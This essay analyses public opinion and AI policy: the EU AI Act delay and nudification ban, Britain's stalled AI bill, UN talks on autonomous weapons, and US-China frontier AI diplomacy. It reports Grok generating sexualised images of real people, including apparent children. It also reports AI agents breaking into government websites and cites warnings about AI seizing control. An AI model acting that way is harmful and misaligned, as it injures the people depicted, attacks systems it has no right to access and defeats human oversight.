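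There is no sign that the public wanted the delay. In a Eurobarometer survey published in February 2025, 84 per cent of people in the EU said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed Germans weeks after their government had backed the postponement, and found that Germans had among the strongest preferences for safety over innovation. But neither survey asked about the delay, and someone who wants strict rules might still accept a later start if it made the rules work better.

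The chief executives made their request four months before the Commission's proposal, and the Commission certainly knew about it. The Commission had also known for some time that the standards were late, yet in July it insisted that it would keep to the timetable. This suggests that pressure from companies and governments mattered, although by November there was also little time left to finish the standards. Public opinion apparently had little effect either way. The Omnibus was not a complete victory for companies, because it also gave the EU's AI Office much stronger supervisory powers (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #34*, 2026).

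### The ban on sexual images

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not ban "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a naked or sexual image. A few weeks later, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

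Victims described their experience in the press, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and the Commission opened an investigation on 26 January 2026. The Parliament then demanded a ban in the Omnibus negotiations. Michael McNamara, one of its two lead negotiators, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" when the two sides reached a deal, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. The final law forbids AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It took effect about seven months after the scandal began and gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply. Under the AI Act, a company that breaks a ban of this kind can be fined up to 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

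In this case, the public reaction came before the policy, legislators must have known about it, and they added a ban that the original proposal lacked. It is harder to tell whether they were responding to the reaction or to the event itself. Members of the Parliament saw the same images as everyone else and might have wanted a ban even if few voters had complained. Women's groups and child-protection charities had also spent years seeking action against apps that digitally undress people. Public anger probably made the ban more urgent and opposition to it more embarrassing, but there was little opposition to overcome because hardly any reputable company depends on these apps. By contrast, thousands of employers and banks use software that the high-risk rules cover.

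The timing also helped, because the Omnibus was already before the Parliament and companies and governments were eager to see it passed before August. Legislators only had to add a clause. Without the Omnibus, the Commission would have had to draft a new bill, and the ban could have taken years.

### Britain's two promises

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. Labour won the election that July, so both promises had the same democratic mandate.

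In June 2025, Parliament made it a crime to create such images without consent. The government brought the offence into force in February 2026, a few weeks after the Grok scandal. In response to the Crime and Policing Act 2026, the communications regulator, Ofcom, has proposed that online services remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report. Ofcom will take comments until 20 January 2027, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The scandal very likely explains the haste in early 2026, but it cannot explain the original promise or the 2025 law, which followed campaigns by victims and members of the House of Lords.

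The British government has repeatedly delayed its promised law on powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, it said it would seek to establish suitable rules for these models but announced no bill. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he expected to legislate within a year. In June 2025 the government postponed the bill again, by at least a year, and was considering a broader one that would also cover copyright. In a transcript published by the UK Parliament, a witness later complained that the public consultation on the bill had also been delayed. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which the witness expected to be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT.

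The UK government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. The next day, Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, presented a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI. According to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026), the government would not support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses and several parties. On 14 September it published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The bill would be much broader than the law Labour had promised. It would ban the most dangerous uses of AI, put stricter duties on riskier systems and make developers responsible for harms they are best placed to prevent. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes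 Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists attempts to infer people's emotions and the misuse of biometric data among the practices the committee wanted to ban, following a public consultation on the details.

### What the British public wants

Three surveys found strong support for regulation, although each asked about something slightly different.

| Survey | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
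| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, late 2024 | What would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% chose laws and regulations, up from 62% two years earlier |
| YouGov for Control AI, January 2025 | Whether developers should have to prove that systems are safe before release | 87% in favour |
| Lundgren and Tallberg, December 2025 | "To what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" | Average of 5.54 out of 7 |

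The YouGov figure needs the most caution, because Control AI campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI and few people would say that a product need not be safe. In the same poll, a smaller majority, 60 per cent, wanted to ban the development of AI more intelligent than humans. The Ada Lovelace and Turing survey is the most useful for judging change, because it covered 3,513 people and repeated a question from 2022–23. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said they had encountered deepfakes at least a few times.

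None of these questions measured salience. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that support for regulating AI did not depend on whether people were on the left or the right. This makes the demand broad but gives parties less reason to compete over it. In the House of Lords, for example, two Conservatives have taken different positions. Holmes (2026), in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, argues for a general AI law and cites the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that current policy is "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". Lord Harper told the Lords in June 2026 that existing regulators should apply common principles and that he did not want a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A voter who wanted an AI law could not get one simply by choosing the other main party.

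### The government's reasons

Ministers mainly argue that Britain should regulate AI at the point of use. Narayan (2026), the minister responsible, applies this to "the vast majority" of AI systems in a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*. For example, a bank that uses AI to approve loans answers to the financial regulator, and an employer that uses it to choose staff must obey equality law. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, gave this view some support when it told the committee that AI raised complex privacy problems but that it could deal with them under existing legislation.

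The committee replied that this approach puts responsibility on the wrong organisation. A small employer that buys a hiring program cannot inspect the model inside it, and the developer can use its contract to make the employer liable for mistakes. Regulators also cannot test a system before its release or stop a dangerous one from going on sale. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but only when developers agree, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*.

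At least 13 British regulators deal with AI, but none specialises in it. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that regulators asked a committee of MPs for money and closer cooperation, and warned that new legal powers alone would not be enough. A badly funded specialist AI regulator could leave people no better protected than they are now.

Economic policy and foreign relations better explain why the promised frontier bill is missing than the argument for regulating AI where people use it. That argument does not explain the bill's absence, because the bill would have covered only a handful of developers and the government could still have regulated "the vast majority" of systems some other way. The government told the Lords in July 2026 that it was preparing a "regulation for growth" bill, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*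 (2026). In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers were delaying the AI bill partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. Britain also wants investment from the American companies that the bill would regulate.

The foreword to the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) sets the aim of making Britain the fastest adopter of AI in the G7, but says people will adopt the technology only if they are confident it is safe. Critics can therefore argue that if 72 per cent would be more comfortable with AI under firmer laws, regulation might speed up adoption. Still, people often use technology they distrust, so ministers could reasonably doubt that a law would change behaviour much.

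In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), civil society groups told the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 17 November 2026 that polls had consistently shown support for AI regulation. They also complained that the government had missed its deadline for answering the committee. In its eventual reply, the government did not commit to an AI bill or a new regulator and said only that ministers would keep the law under review.

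On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must keep control of AI. He announced that he will chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject and promised to seek an international agreement. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also includes a promise to pass a cybersecurity bill, after an attack on the welfare department that the government suspects AI tools made possible. It mentions no bill on AI itself.

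British support for regulation therefore came well before these decisions, and ministers knew about it. Their promise may have been partly a response to it, but nothing suggests that opinion changed in a way that could explain the delay. The next general election need not take place until 2029, and voters who care about AI will probably care more about prices or hospitals. Companies and the American government could react to a bill much sooner.

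### Where visible victims were not enough

In both the EU and Britain, lawmakers acted quickly after a vivid harm with identifiable victims, while general support for safety rules did not prevent delay. A similar scandal in 2023 did not have this effect. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, boys used an AI app to make naked images of more than 20 girls from local schools. The case received attention across Europe that September, as the EU was completing negotiations on the AI Act, but the Act required only that people label deepfakes. Both cases had identifiable victims, but the Spanish images circulated in private chats in one town, whereas Grok, run by a company that regulators already knew well, produced images in public and in enormous numbers.

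The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to reconcile with the pattern. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, partly by using a self-learning program that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Parents lost homes and went into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The AI Act later classed systems that decide who receives benefits as high-risk, perhaps partly in response, but the Omnibus postponed the duties on these systems along with the rest. Governments use such systems themselves, and rules on testing and record-keeping take far more preparation than a ban on one kind of image.

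General safety rules can also survive without obvious victims. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, include duties to assess the risk of large-scale accidents or misuse. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models in late 2023, but the Parliament insisted on them. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not suspend them. ChatGPT made these models famous while the Parliament was amending the law, which may have helped the rules survive. It also helped that the rules affected only a small number of companies. Most of these were American, so European governments had fewer of their own firms to protect. The high-risk rules, by contrast, would have applied to employers, banks and manufacturers in every member state.

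## Autonomous weapons and frontier AI: public caution and fear of rivals

The EU's AI Act does not cover military uses of AI, and no treaty fills the gap. In most countries where pollsters have asked, a majority opposes autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Many people also want companies to slow the development of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems. People fear that the weapons will kill by mistake or with nobody responsible, and that humans will lose control of advanced AI. Leaders in Washington, Moscow and Beijing can all reply that restraint would leave their country exposed to a rival, and American surveys suggest that this argument persuades people.

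### Polls on autonomous weapons

The most useful international poll on autonomous weapons dates from December 2018, when Ipsos surveyed people online in 26 countries for campaigners against the weapons. Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations (UN) was reviewing these weapons, explained how they differ from drones whose targets people choose, and asked how respondents felt about the use of autonomous weapons in war. Sixty-one per cent were opposed and 22 per cent were in favour. Opposition was 60 per cent in China, 59 per cent in Russia and 52 per cent in the United States. When Ipsos repeated the survey in 28 countries about two years later, 62 per cent were opposed.

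The Chinese and Russian publics therefore seemed no more supportive of these weapons than the American public. Two-thirds of opponents said the weapons crossed a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. But the results predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has made armed drones familiar and made Russians more careful about what they tell pollsters. Stressing the absence of human intervention in the question also encourages opposition.

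Campaigners have a legal reason to cite polls showing majority opposition to autonomous weapons. Under the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of war, "the dictates of public conscience" protect people in situations that no treaty covers. Campaigners argue that majority opposition shows what the public conscience requires. Governments disagree about what the clause requires of them, but few other areas of AI policy give public opinion a possible role in the law.

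### How a rival changes the answer

In August 2018 the Brookings Institution asked about 2,000 American internet users whether the United States should develop AI for warfare. Thirty per cent said yes and 39 per cent said no. When Brookings asked the same people what the country should do if its adversaries were already developing such AI, support rose to 45 per cent and opposition fell to 25 per cent. Some respondents may have changed their answer because they thought a different one was expected. "AI for warfare" also covers much more than weapons that choose their own targets.

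Michael Horowitz had already tested the effect more rigorously in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) by randomly varying what Americans read about autonomous weapons before they gave their opinion. People were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to see the weapons used to protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that polls asking about the weapons without context can't show what the public would accept in a real conflict.

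In terms of the thermostat model, the level of weapons the public wants (D) depends partly on what the rival has. Suppose the public in each of two countries wants 10 autonomous weapons plus half as many as the other country owns. Both governments start with 10, so both publics want 15. Once both have 15, both publics want 17.5, and the numbers keep rising towards 20. Each government follows its public at every step, yet both countries end up with twice as many weapons as either public would want if the other country had none.

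The example assumes that people know what the rival has. In practice they learn it mostly from their own government, which can exaggerate the threat and keep the evidence secret. Critics of an elected government can challenge its claims, but they often lack access to the same intelligence.

### Votes at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons every year, after a vote in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state. The figures below come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), and from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

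| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against | Abstained |
| General Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against | Abstained |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Against | Abstained |

None of these resolutions is binding. The 2023 resolution mainly requested a report, while the 2026 resolution called for negotiations on rules. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) criticised even the 2025 text as too modest.

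American resistance to a treaty began before President Trump returned to office. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports that the 2024 resolution did not start negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed them. The American position then hardened. According to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025), the United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but voted against a similar one in 2025, saying the new text risked leading to centralised global control of a critical technology. In June 2026 the United States stayed away from the UN discussions that followed, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026).

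A change of president explains this better than a change in public opinion. Autonomous weapons were not why Americans elected Trump, and no known poll shows that the public had come to favour them.

Military interests also predict the votes better than political systems do. Israel and the United States, both democracies, voted with Russia, Belarus and North Korea in 2026. In December 2025 Britain, France, the United States and Russia, which all have nuclear weapons, opposed a resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems. China's abstentions are harder to interpret. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told reporters that China was being deliberately ambiguous, because it supports a binding agreement only once "conditions have matured".

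### The review conference in Geneva

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

In early September 2026 the members agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Nicole van Rooijen of Stop Killer Robots told krone.at, in *Fortschritt bei Regulierung von „Killer-Robotern“*, that the text affirmed the need for human control, but that the United States, Russia and others had tried to weaken it. RBC-Ukraine reported that the United States and Russia had removed a requirement that a person check AI-chosen targets before a strike.

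The review conference opened on 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to start negotiating rules, and about 100 supported making them legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. The talks lasted until the early morning of 21 November, when the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. Government experts will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

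Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* attributes the weak result to Russian opposition. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary of a Guardian report, diplomats said Russia had deliberately wasted time while the American delegation looked for a compromise. Fear of rivals may not have been Russia's only motive, since Russia was also trying to stop the EU from using the conference to condemn the war in Ukraine.

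Like Russia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted a treaty, preferring a non-binding agreement. Opposition to the weapons had been especially strong in Turkey and South Korea in the 2018 Ipsos poll. China was among the countries that supported a new protocol or said they were ready to support one. It risked little by doing so while Russia was blocking the agreement, but its position was still closer to the majority view in the poll than those of several elected governments.

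Public opposition came before these decisions, and campaigners had told diplomats about it for years. It may have helped keep the subject on the UN's agenda, but there is no evidence that it changed the American or Russian position. Both governments had military reasons to keep their options open. In the United States, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human judgement in military AI, but *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that neither has passed. In September the defence secretary announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

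### Slowing down frontier AI

Polls on frontier AI show similar caution. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent said companies should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it, while only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The Chinese students surveyed in 2024 were much less cautious, but they were asked about a six-month pause, not about requiring proof of safety.

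After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump cited the rivalry with China as his reason for "not going to be putting on brakes". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that America led China by at least a year and that "they" wanted to stop its progress. The White House Accord, which he signed a few days later, did not require companies to slow down.

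At the same summit, the two governments agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue in November on the technology's risks and benefits. *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide on Major* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, links to an 11 November report that the dialogue had begun. Neither government appears to have published results. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on 19 November, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*.

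Trump and Xi met again that day in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first commitment would bar a drone from choosing to attack a single soldier, but the second might not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement ("SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence").

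Trump seems more willing to accept limits in a private understanding with China than in a global agreement. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen but said that he and Xi wanted moderate safety rules. Trump agreed to the dialogue with China weeks before the midterm elections, so it may partly reflect American public concern. A simpler explanation is that AI agents had broken into government websites that year, and each government wanted a way to find out whether the other was attacking it.

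### Scientists and advisers in China

Chinese leaders began to discuss catastrophic AI risk without any visible public demand. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Sheehan described how concern spread from prominent scientists to policy circles. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI safety.

The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 helps distinguish expert influence from public pressure. It barely mentioned jobs, despite that summer's outcry in Wuhan, yet it already warned that future AI might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. Scientists had discussed that danger for years, but no strike or wave of complaints had raised it.

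Some of those scientists are close to the government. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi among the leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, has called for attention to "existential risks". Zeng warned the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must keep improving measures "to forestall loss of control".

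MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international halt to superintelligence, so it has reason to collect encouraging statements. Its list shows that scientists held these views and had access to officials, but not that they persuaded Xi. He may also have found the language useful for presenting China as a responsible power, especially to developing countries. Still, scientists are a more likely source of it than the public, for whom loss of control has been a remote issue.

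In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Alvin Wang Graylin, Paul Triolo and colleagues, analysts who attended the Shanghai conference disagree about how far official thinking has changed. Graylin writes that when Chinese regulators talk about AI safety, they still mainly mean control of information. He expects proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thinks officials would be more receptive to cooperation against criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Chinese developers told him they treated safety as a matter of complying with government rules. Triolo, by contrast, calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and describes a growing network of Chinese laboratories and institutes that test advanced models.

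Both can be right, because they describe different parts of the system. Leaders' speeches and voluntary frameworks now mention loss of control, and researchers have money and facilities to study it. But binding rules for companies still deal mostly with content, personal data and users' welfare. Triolo himself notes that Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the most capable Chinese evaluator, appears to have no legal power to demand access to other companies' models before release. If Beijing gave it that power, that would be much better evidence that officials had accepted the scientists' argument than another speech would be.

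### Whether public fear holds democracies back

Many American politicians and companies argue that caution is too risky for democracies. They reason that frightened voters will force elected governments to slow AI down, while authoritarian rivals carry on and gain a decisive military or economic advantage. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said that America "must stay ahead" because its best defence against dangerous Chinese models was its own laboratories.

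So far, voters have slowed AI very little. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, and the American government opposes binding limits on autonomous weapons. Local and state limits on data centres are the main exception. Democracies may also adopt AI more slowly because their citizens trust it less, but slow adoption is a different problem from falling behind in development.

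Authoritarian states can restrict AI too, but China's restrictions serve social stability and state control more than protection from catastrophe. China has binding rules on algorithms, AI-made content and companion chatbots, and it froze new robotaxi permits in 2026. Chinese developers told Graylin that they found existing rules burdensome, and the authorities were reportedly considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. These restrictions have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing strong models. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces are also trying to use AI to make decisions faster than their opponents.

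The United States also started with a large financial advantage. Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, nearly 12 times China's $9.3 billion. These figures leave out much Chinese state funding and what large technology companies in both countries spend on their own projects. Chips are another obstacle for China. Practitioners told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that leading Chinese models still relied largely on foreign chips accessed through partners abroad. American export controls have probably slowed Chinese AI more than public fear has slowed American AI.

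The larger the United States' lead in AI, the more it can slow down for safety and still stay ahead. A safety rule that delays every new American model by three months would cut a 12-month lead to nine months, but a four-month lead to only one. Trump's estimate that the lead is a year or more therefore weakens his own case against slowing down. He could reply that America should keep as large a lead as possible, but that argument would rule out caution no matter how large the lead was.

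A lead over China also offers no protection if an American company loses control of its own system. The agents that entered American and Australian government websites in 2026 belonged to OpenAI, although Bessent said that AI attacks came from Chinese models.

The argument about democratic disadvantage is therefore a weak description of events so far. It could become stronger if Chinese companies catch up or if opposition to data centres spreads. A supporter could also argue that America would be even further ahead if its public were less worried, and comparing the two countries can't disprove this.

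### Whether public pressure makes promises more credible

Public pressure could also help a democracy reach an agreement with a rival. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon argued that leaders suffer politically at home when they make a public threat and then back down, an effect he called an audience cost. Elected leaders can lose office over a broken commitment, so foreign governments have more reason to believe them. In survey experiments, Michael Tomz (2007) found that people disapproved more of a president who made a threat and abandoned it than of one who stayed out of the dispute.

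The same reasoning can apply to promises. Suppose an American president signs an agreement to test every frontier model before release, and most voters strongly support it. If he later lets a company skip the tests, journalists and the opposition can expose him, and he may lose votes. Chinese officials who understand this can trust his promise more. A Chinese promise is harder to trust because voters can't punish the Party and censors can delete reports of a violation. Party elites may punish a leader who embarrasses them, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they would.

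American behaviour gives Chinese officials good reason to doubt this. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal his predecessor had negotiated, and voters still returned him to office in 2024. Several Chinese participants told Graylin that they wanted to cooperate on AI but did not expect the United States to honour an agreement. Elections can weaken a promise as well as enforce it, since a new president may have won by opposing it. Voters will punish a breach only if they notice it and care about it, and so far few Americans have treated AI as their top issue when voting.

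Inspection could make up for some of this distrust. Graylin points to the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their navies even though they expected to remain enemies. He proposes that the United States and China agree on what counts as an AI incident and recognise the same safety tests. Published test results would also help American voters hold their government to its commitments. They can't do this with the understanding Bessent described in Shenzhen, because neither government has published what it promised.
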